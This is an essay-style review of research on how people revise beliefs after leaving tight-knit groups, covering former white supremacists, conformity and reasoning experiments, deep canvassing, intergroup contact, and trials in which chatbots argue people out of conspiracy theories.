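The surveys describe average differences, mostly among people who had never been very devout. *Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) covers people whose former group had taken up most of their lives. The researchers interviewed 68 men and 21 women who had spent between three and twenty-one years in the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups, racist skinhead gangs or Christian Identity, a racist religious movement. Each interview lasted at least four hours. All 89 considered themselves to have left, some more than a decade earlier.

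Of these, 74 had found leaving substantially difficult and 15 said it was not that hard. Sixty-two described urges to go back to hating or some kind of relapse, a figure that does not separate people who felt an urge from people who acted on one. Thirty-five called hate an addiction. One man, Carter, said he had learned to hate in less than two years and needed nine to unlearn it. (All the names are pseudonyms.)

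Simi and colleagues distinguish momentary flashes from situational relapses. During a flash, old thoughts, feelings or bodily reactions return without affecting what the person does. During a relapse, the person briefly behaves like a white supremacist again. Teddy, a former racist skinhead, had flashes when he watched films about the Second World War. Even when the Germans were losing, he would get goose bumps when he noticed a swastika in the background.

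Bonnie relapsed in a fast-food restaurant. She had gone back to complain that part of her order was missing, and the woman at the counter, whom she took to be Mexican, accused her of trying to get free food. Bonnie shouted a racist insult and "White power", gave a Nazi salute and walked out. She was ashamed afterwards, and still found it painful to talk about. She had left the movement only recently, but relapses can also happen years later. Jackson had been out for more than fifteen years and had become a civil rights activist when he heard that his daughter was seeing someone partly Hispanic. He shouted at her about bloodlines until she cried. It took him about half an hour to realise what he had done.

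Many of the interviewees tried to interrupt such reactions by talking to themselves. Darren drove a lorry in New Mexico, and when another driver cut him off, he would start making assumptions about the man's licence and immigration status. Then he would tell himself to let it go, that the man might be having a bad day, and that "you're not that guy anymore". Teddy dropped to his knees and prayed. He said he had exchanged one idol for another, which suggests that his new faith gave him support, but perhaps not much more independence.

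Simi and colleagues report mixed results for self-talk. They think each success may also build a person's confidence that change is possible. That is plausible, but they couldn't compare people who used self-talk with people who didn't, and those best able to control their urges this way may have had the weakest urges.

They use the word "addiction" carefully, without proposing a new diagnosis, and say they are more interested in the unwanted thoughts and reactions people describe than in whether anyone is really addicted. They recognise that Americans tend to explain bad behaviour in medical terms, and that a former white supremacist may find it easier to believe they had an addiction than that they were cruel. Later, though, they argue that the distinction between real and figurative addiction is misleading, since doctors also diagnose addiction partly by asking people about their urges.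 This seems too quick, because someone who gives up heroin has withdrawal symptoms that other people can observe, and the interviews contain no comparable evidence. Melanie, once in the American Nazi Party, may be right that a week of white power music would put her back in her old mindset, but she was only predicting it.

The interviews probably overstate how common these experiences are, because the researchers, like Gould, found people partly through public speakers and organisations such as Life After Hate. Even so, lingering ideas had troubled Gould's interviewees less than loneliness.

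### Why an old reaction survives a change of mind

Habit is the simplest explanation for what remains after people leave. Van Tongeren told the John Templeton Foundation about friends who are no longer religious but still pause before a meal, as if waiting for someone to say a blessing. They can do this without believing anything about God. They have sat down to eat thousands of times, and they pause before they think about whether it makes sense.

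Simi and colleagues describe the same thing using the sociologist Paul DiMaggio's scheme, which classifies thinking as automatic or deliberate and as "hot" (emotional) or "cold". Bonnie's outburst was automatic and hot, as was Jackson's until he began to think about it. This would explain why a person can sincerely reject an idea and still act on it when tired, angry or surprised. Argument works on deliberate thought, and Jackson had already rejected the idea deliberately, so he needed half an hour to think rather than more persuasion.

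Some automatic reactions do not come from having belonged to a belief community. Medical Xpress (2017) describes an experiment in which nonbelievers sweated more when they dared God to do harm than when they voiced similar wishes without mentioning God, such as that their parents would drown. It suggests that anyone who lives in a religious culture may pick up such responses. We can call a reaction a residue of membership only if we know that people who never belonged have less of it.

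Residue may also include beliefs that a person has never examined. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that social workers want to break up families, but would have put it at 10% if the elders hadn't told her so. When she stops trusting the elders, she should go back to 10%. But she has to remember where she got the idea, and after twenty years it may feel like something she just knows. She has no reminder to check it until a social worker calls. Nguyen's social epistemic reboot would remove this belief because it involves throwing out everything at once, whereas people who leave in the ordinary way revise only the beliefs that come up.

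Carter's group had taught him a racist reading of the Bible, and long after he left he could find no other meaning in the text. He did not open it for years. He had rejected the group's conclusion but still read the way it had taught him to. Noticing this might have been enough if it had only been a bad habit, but he had to learn the scriptures again from a different point of view.

Experiments on misinformation point to another difficulty, which is that people can keep relying on a claim after they learn it is false. Psychologists call this the "continued influence effect." In a well-known experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint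 or gas when asked questions such as why there had been so much smoke. They did so less often when the reports also suggested another cause, such as arson.

One explanation is that when a correction removes the cause of an event without supplying another, people fall back on the only cause they have. A group's doctrine may explain much of someone's life, including why strangers were rude and why a prayer seemed to work. Once she gives it up, those things still need explaining. This may be part of why Allison Gornik's evidence on crime persuaded Adrianne Black relatively easily. The research on sentencing cast doubt on what white nationalists inferred from the crime figures and gave Black another way to explain them.

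The comparison is limited because the readers had known about the paint for only a few minutes and had no reason to want it to be there. Ruth will have heard the elders' claims for years from people she loved, and may have organised her life around them. The experiment shows that a claim can keep influencing people after it is corrected, even when they have no loyalty to it. Nobody knows how much of what stays with former members persists in this way.

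### Whether residue is a mistake

The word "residue" suggests something to clean off. That fits Teddy and Darren, who do not want the reactions they describe. But the surveys count anything that former believers share with believers, including giving money to children's charities. If Ruth's congregation taught her to visit the sick every week, and she still does it ten years after leaving, her visits count as residue, though it is hard to see what is wrong with them.

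A value is not mistaken just because a bad teacher taught it. The test seems to be whether Ruth would still hold it if she remembered where it came from and had heard the objections to it. If she thinks it over and decides that sick people are lonely and that she can do something about it, the value is now hers, regardless of why the elders taught it.

She has to reflect using the values she already has. If obedience seems good to her because she values humility, and she learned humility from the elders too, her reflection may only confirm what they taught, as the inquiries of Nguyen's teenager did. This is a real worry, but it applies to everyone. People who grew up without religion also learned their values from somebody and judge each one by the others. The surveys use them as a baseline for convenience, which doesn't make their answers right. It probably helps to hear from people who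 learned different values, and to notice which of one's own values would be embarrassing to explain to them.

Former believers have less room to keep beliefs about facts. Someone who still expects hell but no longer believes in God has kept a conclusion and dropped the usual reason for it. She might have another reason, but if she cannot find one, she should believe it less, even though deciding this may not make the belief go away. Teddy's goose bumps, by contrast, are neither true nor false, and he can regret them without having made an error.

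Rejecting things because the group approved of them is no safer than keeping them. A former member who refuses all advice because the elders gave so much of it still lets the elders decide what she does. The former believers who value hedonism more than people who were never religious do may have thought carefully about pleasure, or they may be reacting against their old religion.

### Whether new company removes it

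Brent, a former member of the neo-Nazi group Volksfront, was married to a Black woman when Simi and colleagues interviewed him, but he still could not stop listening to neo-Nazi rock. He said he no longer had the same thoughts or feelings, and that the music was good apart from the lyrics and took him back to his glory days. Close relationships outside a group, even a marriage, do not seem to be enough to remove every trace of it.

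We can learn less from Brent's case about whether relationships help people revise their beliefs. He still liked the music but, by his own account, no longer held the beliefs. His wife may have contributed a lot to that change, or he may have revised his beliefs before he met her. He might also have felt a stronger pull without her. If relationships mainly change what people believe about others, while songs stay in memory whatever anyone believes, we should expect roughly what happened to Brent. Alicia, who had avoided such music for years, also found scraps of it coming into her head.

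Spending time with religious people may help sustain religious residue in those who have left. *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously* (DeWall and Van Tongeren, 2022) reports three studies in which 2,214 people said how much they would pay for religious products. Former believers would pay less than current believers but more than people who had never been religious. Taking part in rituals and spending time with religious people statistically accounted for the difference. For example, a former believer who still has Sunday lunch with her parents will hear grace and perhaps buy a christening present. But people who keep more of their religion may also prefer religious friends, in which case the residue would explain the company they keep.

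Unlike a lapsed churchgoer, Ruth would lose the people who might keep her old habits alive. These findings suggest she might shed some of the residue faster, but she would lose much more by leaving.

Former believers' moral attitudes may also drift towards those of never-religious people as the years pass, according to *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021). But its sample was 2,071 adolescents and young adults. Because they were all about the same age, those who had left longest ago had also left youngest, and had the least religion to begin with. Their residue might have faded, or they might never have had much. The study of political views used a sample of the same size from the same survey and found no gradual fading, because former believers' politics already matched those of the never religious.

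Among the former white supremacists, Jackson recovered faster than Bonnie, and he had a new cause and presumably new friends. Bonnie hid the swastika tattoo on her foot whenever she left the house and thought she was not important enough to interview. Simi and colleagues suggest that people struggle more when they have found no other source of self-worth. This fits what Gould's interviewees said about loneliness, but Jackson also had fifteen more years to recover, and we cannot tell from two people which of these made the difference.

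A friend could do some of what Darren does for himself, such as suggesting that the other driver is having a bad day. A friend is also well placed to notice a belief that Ruth takes for common knowledge, because it will sound odd to them. But the friend has to be there at the time, or Ruth has to remember to ask. Darren was driving when his old thoughts came back, and by the time he could have told anyone about the other driver, he had already either let it go or failed to.

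## Experiments on changing one's mind alone and with other people

People who leave a community choose much of their own company, so it is hard to tell how that company affected their beliefs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets a partner, an argument or a conversation. If the groups then differ, it is unlikely to be because people who already had doubts sought out company.

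Most participants in these experiments were students, voters and people doing paid tasks online, not members of closed communities. A voter who changes her mind about immigration after talking to a canvasser does not lose her family over it, and she has probably not been taught for years that people like the canvasser serve the devil. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to how Ruth would respond, and most effects would presumably be smaller for her. The experiments are more useful for distinguishing the ways another person can help.

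### One person who breaks ranks

Ruth's doubts began when the elders' written record contradicted her memory and nobody else objected. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) put students in a simpler version of that position. Seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one was a real subject, and the others worked for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

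People who match lines by length without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. In Asch's experiments, the 123 real subjects went along with the majority's mistakes 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did. Asch then added someone who broke with the majority.

| Who answered besides the subject | Subject's wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Unanimous majority | 37% |
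| Majority, plus a partner who was right | about 9% |
| Majority, plus a dissenter who was less wrong than the majority | about 25% |
| Majority, plus a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority | 9% |

The dissenter in the bottom row disagreed with both the subject and the majority, so he gave no testimony for the right answer. He still helped the subject about as much as the truthful partner did, perhaps because he showed that a person could disagree without anything bad happening. This is closer to belonging than to testimony, since the subject was no longer the only person who disagreed with the majority.

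Participants made errors 3.6% of the time when facing one opponent and 31.8% of the time when facing three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. If Ruth's congregation works like this, one member who openly disagrees could matter more than dozens who repeat the doctrine.

How a subject loses such a partner also matters. In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 subjects never gave in. He then joined the majority, and the subjects began to conform about as often as people who had never had a partner, so practice at resisting had not made them more independent. When the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. Suppose another member privately told Ruth that he remembered the meeting as she did. If he later took it back in front of the elders, she might be no more confident than before,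 but if he moved to another town, she might keep some of her confidence.

Subjects felt warmly towards a truthful partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had held out. So former members may understate how much outsiders helped them, as well as exaggerate it.

Asch measured what people said in front of others, which may differ from what they believed. Some told him afterwards that they had decided they were wrong, and others said they had not wanted to spoil his results. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, most of those who yielded knew privately that the majority was wrong, and a British replication in 1980 found almost no conformity. A partner may therefore do more to help people say what they already think than to change what they think. That would still help people in a congregation who hide their doubts.

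### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Someone who agrees with Ruth can give her courage but is poorly placed to find her mistakes. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge an argument differently when they think it came from someone else. In an online experiment, 237 Americans answered five short logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answers.

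For one problem, the researchers told participants they had given an answer that wasn't theirs, and presented their real answer and argument as a stranger's. When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, and the main analysis left them out. The others rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

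A second experiment, with 174 people, added a step in which participants gave a quick answer before writing a justification. Writing the justification seldom led them to change their answer, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). When participants were shown their own arguments as if a stranger had written them, those who didn't notice rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of their arguments for right ones.

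Trouche and colleagues also report that the share of right answers in this group rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment. But the researchers had told everyone who was wrong that they had originally chosen the right answer, so about 59% would have ended up right if everyone had just kept the answer attributed to them. The difference between 66% and 41% is better evidence, because simply keeping an answer would not produce it.

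Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. People who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems, so those who missed it may simply have paid little attention to their own answers. More careful reasoners might be able to criticize their own answers without having them presented as someone else's.

Still, the experiment isolates the second kind of help fairly well. The supposed stranger knew nothing the participant did not, and only had to hold a different view. Allison Gornik also had no evidence when she first asked Adrianne Black to explain her beliefs. Writing may have helped Ali Millar in the same way, if she reread her work after enough time for it to seem like someone else's.

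### Why reasoning might work better in company

Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers on that study, had already proposed an explanation with the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. Their paper *Why do humans reason?* argues that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and judge one another's arguments. Someone who wants to persuade looks for reasons on their own side, and can start with a weak one because the listener will point out its flaws. The listener has to be more careful to avoid being misled. A person thinking alone produces reasons as a speaker does, but has no listener to object to them.

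Their most striking evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the other two could. About 10% of people solve it alone, but the success rate reached 80% in groups that discussed it.

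Some groups must have worked out the answer together, because groups succeed more often than they would just by including someone who can solve the puzzle alone. If one person in ten can solve it, a group of five has only a 41% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.9⁵). Mercier and Sperber add that, according to transcripts, most people gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, rather than deferring to whoever seemed clever. Paying people to get the answer right generally does not help.

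People can recognise the right answer to these puzzles once someone explains it. Nobody can show in the same way whether Ruth's elders speak for God, so the better argument may not persuade people.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. When everyone in a group already agrees, members offer reasons for the same side, nobody criticises those reasons, and everyone may leave more convinced. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization. Mercier and Sperber object to calling it a law, because it occurs in artificial settings where people debate even though they agree. They point out that groups that begin divided often end up less extreme.

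However, a congregation is often such a setting, since its members already agree and meet regularly to go over why they are right. The theory implies that Ruth would reason better with people who disagree and say so, and that more discussion with contented members might strengthen her belief. By reporting one another's doubts, members prevent discussions that could help them.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

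Deep canvassing has been used to test persuasion on beliefs people care about more than Asch's lines or Mercier's puzzles. Canvassers go door to door and ask voters about their own experiences as well as offering arguments. An early study of the method, on same-sex marriage, was retracted in 2015, but its critics David Broockman and Joshua Kalla told Retraction Watch in *Science advances incrementally* (2016) that the retraction left the idea unproven but did not disprove it.

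They then ran their own trial. Miami-Dade County had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied volunteers and staff who called on voters unannounced. A conversation lasted about ten minutes and went as follows:

1. The canvasser says that the voter may have to decide whether to keep the law, and asks for the voter's views and reasons.
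2. The canvasser plays a video with arguments on both sides and explains what "transgender" means.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when other people judged the voter negatively for being different.
4. The canvasser encourages the voter to see a likeness between that experience and a transgender person's.
5. The canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind, and how.

The researchers chose at random which households would discuss transgender people and which would discuss recycling. The 501 people who came to the door also answered a series of surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. Those who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a "feeling thermometer", a larger change than the 8.5 points by which Americans warmed to gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. They were still more accepting three months later.

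They also supported the law more than the recycling group did, once the survey explained the term "transgender". An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and the advertisement's effect had faded by the three-month survey. So the effect of a short conversation with a stranger can outlast that of at least one hostile message, though Ruth has heard far more than one.

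Later trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) compared two versions of a conversation about unauthorised immigrants with a brief chat about something else, among 2,374 people in Tennessee and California. The full version included arguments, an exchange of personal stories and non-judgmental listening. It improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, half the effect in Miami. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who had the full conversation would have a more favourable attitude than one from the comparison group about 52% of the time. The short version had the same arguments without the stories and listening, and had no detectable effect.

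This seems to support Black's view that evidence moved her only because the people offering it mattered to her. But the full version added both stories and listening, so the trial could not show which of them caused the effect.

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested the effects of persuasive stories and good listening separately. Trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser listened well and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think more about what they heard, but did not make the story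 more persuasive.

Asking voters for their own stories may be unnecessary too. Kalla and Broockman (2023) found in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* that hearing about an outgroup member's experience was enough, and that leaving out the request for a similar experience did not weaken the effect. They argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that canvassers can likewise become less hostile to their opponents by hearing what voters tell them.

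A story about someone's life is a kind of testimony, and respectful listening is closest to recognition, so these results favour testimony over recognition. But listening may have mattered little because the call lasted only ten minutes and participants had agreed to join it. It might matter more over two years of dinners that Black could have stopped attending, because a person who feels judged may leave before hearing the story. *Listen for a change?* did not test that. *Listening to understand* (2024) instead proposes that speakers feel more at ease with a good listener and may then moderate their own views, whether or not the listener is trying to persuade them.

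### From one outsider to outsiders in general

If Ruth comes to trust her colleague, she may conclude that the elders were wrong about outsiders, or only that they were wrong about him. Psychologists who research prejudice have studied a similar step. In 1954 Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the support of those in authority.

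A well-known 2006 review of 515 studies seemed to confirm that contact between groups reduces prejudice, but only 5% of them were experiments. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, a 2019 review by Paluck and colleagues, found just 27 randomised experiments that measured results at least a day later. Thirteen of these studied college students, and none of the 27 tested contact between races among people over 25. The review concluded that the question was still open.

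Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, gathered 41 experiments with a total of 39,623 participants. The researchers had publicly registered their main measures in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. Contact with another group improved attitudes and behaviour towards it by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 in the 2019 review. The effect was no larger in experiments that met all of Allport's conditions in person. Even eight weeks of sharing a room in the Norwegian army had limited effects.

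Within the same experiments, contact improved relations with the particular people met by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations more than it improved views or treatment of their whole group. In one experiment, Iraqi Christians who played football in mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims six months after the programme ended. But the researcher found no effect on whether they visited a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or gave money to a mixed charity.

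Black made the same distinction when she kept both her Jewish friends and her beliefs about Jews. This is a problem for Nguyen's hope that a trusted outsider could prompt a member to re-examine whom she trusts, especially if the elders accept that a few outsiders are decent.

Contact with another group can also make people less willing to engage with it. A trial in Lebanon placed Lebanese and Syrian young people in mixed or separate classes for twelve weeks. According to Lowe, those in mixed classes expressed less prejudice afterwards but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture, mainly because of the Lebanese participants. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025), who ran the trial, found that lessons in empathy modestly reduced prejudice without such a backlash, so lessons about other people may sometimes do more than contact with them.

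One experiment in Lowe's review nearly compares reflecting alone with reflecting with someone else. Erin Rossiter and Taylor Carlson randomly assigned Americans either to discuss the 2020 election online with a supporter of the other party or to write an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked felt 0.36 standard deviations less animosity towards the other party. This effect is large for the field, but participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and people can feel less hostile without changing their beliefs. Most of the online experiments in the review used only text messages. A chatbot could have sent the same messages, but participants would not have learned from them that a real supporter of the other party could be reasonable.

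## Experiments in which an AI argues against a belief

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a chatbot can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories by arguing with them. In most of these trials, believers became noticeably less certain after a conversation of ten minutes or less. The trials are the strongest challenge to the claim that people need other people to revise their beliefs, because the believers had no relationship with the chatbot and made no friends by talking to it.

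### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported the first large trial, with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The researchers published correction data in September 2026, and the abstract that accompanies the dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, now counts 2,044 believers in the main analyses. A dialogue went as follows:

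1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible, and then the evidence that convinced them.
2. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo condenses this into one sentence. The participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the analysis leaves out anyone below 50.
3. The participant learns that they are about to talk to an AI. The model receives their reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory is wrong.
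4. The model answers the participant's own evidence, often in several hundred words. The participant replies, and they go on for three rounds, which take about eight minutes.
5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

A comparison group talked with the model about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the comparison group in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Believers in the treatment group lost about a fifth of their confidence. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that their belief had recovered.

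These effects come to 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, at least nine times the 0.08 that Kalla and Broockman found for conversations about immigrants. Part of the gap comes from how researchers calculate effect sizes. When a trial keeps only people who rate a belief at 50 or more, their ratings start close together, so the same change in points equals more standard deviations. In a later experiment of the same kind, a fall of 10.9 points was 0.7 standard deviations based on the spread of ratings before the conversation. Based on the spread afterwards, it was 0.44, which is still large for research on persuasion.

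A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. The chatbot did not lower their belief in these, although there were too few cases to estimate the effect well.

### Answering the believer's own reasons

The first trial could not show which part of the conversation changed people's minds, because the chatbot was well informed, patient, polite and apparently neutral all at once. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed such features one at a time in *Just the Facts*, randomly assigning 1,290 believers to eight versions of the dialogue.

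| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants take part in a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| The rated sentence omits the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
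| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. The model could call the theory false but not explain why, so it used sympathy, analogies and appeals to think of the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. Even the 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate this version's effect, because the experiment had no control group that discussed something else. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in such a group. A 2025 draft of the paper, *Just the facts*, based on 1,297 participants, reported no effect for this version.

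The other versions produced similar figures, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality could still contribute two or three points.

In the canvassing trials, a story about an immigrant reduced prejudice, while here stories without facts did little. This is probably because a story can change how someone feels about immigrants, but a story about a grieving firefighter isn't evidence of why a building fell.

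The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether participants needed a conversation. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message written for that participant lowered it by 11.8. A fact sheet written for everybody seems to do much less. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people with conspiratorial views about two recent events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a chatbot about the event reduced belief by about six points more than reading a list of 15 checked facts did.

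A general list of rebuttals may miss a believer's own reasons because those reasons vary so much. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues collected explanations from 112 people who believed that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. Of the supporting claims, 60% were each made by only one person. No leaflet could answer them all, and almost no one could do so on the spot. Allison Gornik spent months reading studies to answer one believer, Adrianne Black.

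Many participants did not change their minds. *Just the Facts* analysed explanations from 1,058 people in the versions that used facts, of whom 584 had lowered their rating and 474 had not. Those who had lowered it mostly credited facts and logic, while the others complained of thin evidence or bias.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

Annie Duke, a psychologist and poker champion quoted in Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed*, suggested another explanation, that people are more open-minded with a machine because they do not feel they are facing an opponent. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect depends on people knowing that they are talking to an AI. Its 955 participants held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts would reject, such as an unconventional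 theory of disease. Each exchanged two rounds of messages with the model GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and in half the cases they also gave the model a more human tone.

Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that conspiracy beliefs fell by about 12 points and the other beliefs by about 6. Neither the label nor the tone made a measurable difference. Boissin told Dolan that a person with the same knowledge could probably have done as well, but that it is extremely difficult for a human to assemble so much information during a conversation.

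The experiment is a limited test of whether the source matters, because only 45% of the people in the "expert" group later described the speaker as human, and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. Under either label, the speaker was also a stranger whom nobody had specifically warned participants about. Boissin does not conclude that the source never matters, and plans to test chatbots that participants have reason to distrust.

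Other results suggest that the source matters somewhat. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments with 2,594 people and finds that belief fell by about two points more for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by nearly 11 points. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to see a chatbot as politically biased. Those people found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

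The last result is closest to Ruth's situation, since her elders discredit outsiders before she hears them. If they told her that chatbots repeat apostate lies, she would probably learn less from one and might not try again. A finding in *Just the Facts* may be related. Participants who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak changed their minds less than others. They may have heard only bad arguments, or learned to find good ones unconvincing.

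### Prejudice, elections and breaking news

Rabb and colleagues tested whether an AI could weaken belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, since beliefs tied to prejudice or party might be harder to shift than beliefs about the moon landings. Among 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory, those who argued about it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 13 points more confidence in it than those who talked with the model about working from home. They also lost 9 points more than people who only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, so disapproval alone does not explain the change. The effect was weaker among those who believed the most antisemitic theories.

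On average, the dialogue did not make participants feel more favourably towards Jews, but it raised ratings by about 7 points out of 100 among the 266 who had started out unfavourable. For these participants, weakening a belief seems to have improved their feelings towards Jews, at least briefly. Black, by contrast, had liked her Jewish friends for some time without giving up her beliefs about Jews.

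About half of each person's change in belief remained a month later. The dialogue group's average fell from 82 to 67 and then rose only to 70, which suggests that more of the change lasted. But belief had also fallen in the comparison group by then, which the chatbot could not have caused, so half is the safer figure. The effect was much less durable than in the first trial, where it had not diminished after two months.

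The results for election denial were weaker still. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran two experiments, reported in *Dialogues on Democracy*, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Tailored factual dialogues lowered their belief in these claims by roughly two to four and a half points, depending on the measure and on whom the analysis included. In the 2024 trial, belief fell by more than 10 points among people who chose to discuss election fraud. The dialogues in the first experiment also did not increase participants' confidence that officials would count the 2024 votes fairly.

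In the second experiment's planned analysis, a chatbot that contradicted participants without using facts lowered their belief that fraud had decided the election by 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the factual chatbot. But only the factual chatbot made them less sure of the claim they had stated in their own words. The finding that facts account for nearly all of the effect may therefore not hold for every belief, although differences this small are hard to interpret.

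Conway (2025), in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found that the typical participant's belief did not change at all. But only 15 people discussed the election, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Average belief can also fall when the typical participant's does not, if a few people change a lot.

When a theory is about breaking news, nobody has yet gathered the evidence against it. In the two experiments on the attacks on Trump and Kirk, belief still fell by about 7 points more than in a group that discussed cats and dogs. Because almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, the model relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories, and more on pointing out how much was unknown. That is a reasonable response to someone with a firm opinion about a week-old event, but the results also show that a chatbot can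 weaken a belief without much evidence against it. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model even insisted that he had not been murdered.

The follow-ups had mixed results. Two months after the first attack, a second gunman hid on Trump's property. People who had discussed the first attack with the chatbot had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a later attack on a church in Michigan and found no difference between the groups. The chatbot group endorsed other popular conspiracy theories slightly less, by about 3 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer.

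### Asking questions instead

In street epistemology, a questioner asks how someone arrived at a belief and whether that is a reliable way to find the truth. Gornik's first conversations with Black worked in much the same way. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot this role and told it to ask questions without supplying facts.

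The researchers surveyed 2,036 Americans and, for most of those who believed a conspiracy theory, picked one that the person had rated at least 6 out of 10. One group talked with the chatbot, which asked first for their reasons and then for their doubts. A second group wrote down their doubts without the chatbot, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing. All three groups became less sure of the theory, with no statistically significant differences between them. A fourth group wrote down their doubts about a harmless claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their confidence in it fell by about as much.

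The study had no group that simply rated the same belief twice, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people can revise their beliefs by thinking alone. The researchers had chosen beliefs with high ratings, and some people who give a high rating once will give a lower one the next time without having reflected. Even listing reasons in favour of a theory appeared to weaken belief in it, which makes this explanation more likely. Another explanation, more favourable to thinking alone, is that people who try to spell out their reasons discover how few they have.

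None of the tasks had a clear effect on people who said it was "extremely important" to them that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that this question measured how sure people were of being right. The third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere did not change either. Factual dialogues have done better with committed people. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, those who called their theory very important still moved by about 10 points, compared with 15 for everyone else. But the two studies used different scales and different people, so comparing them does not establish that facts work better than questions.

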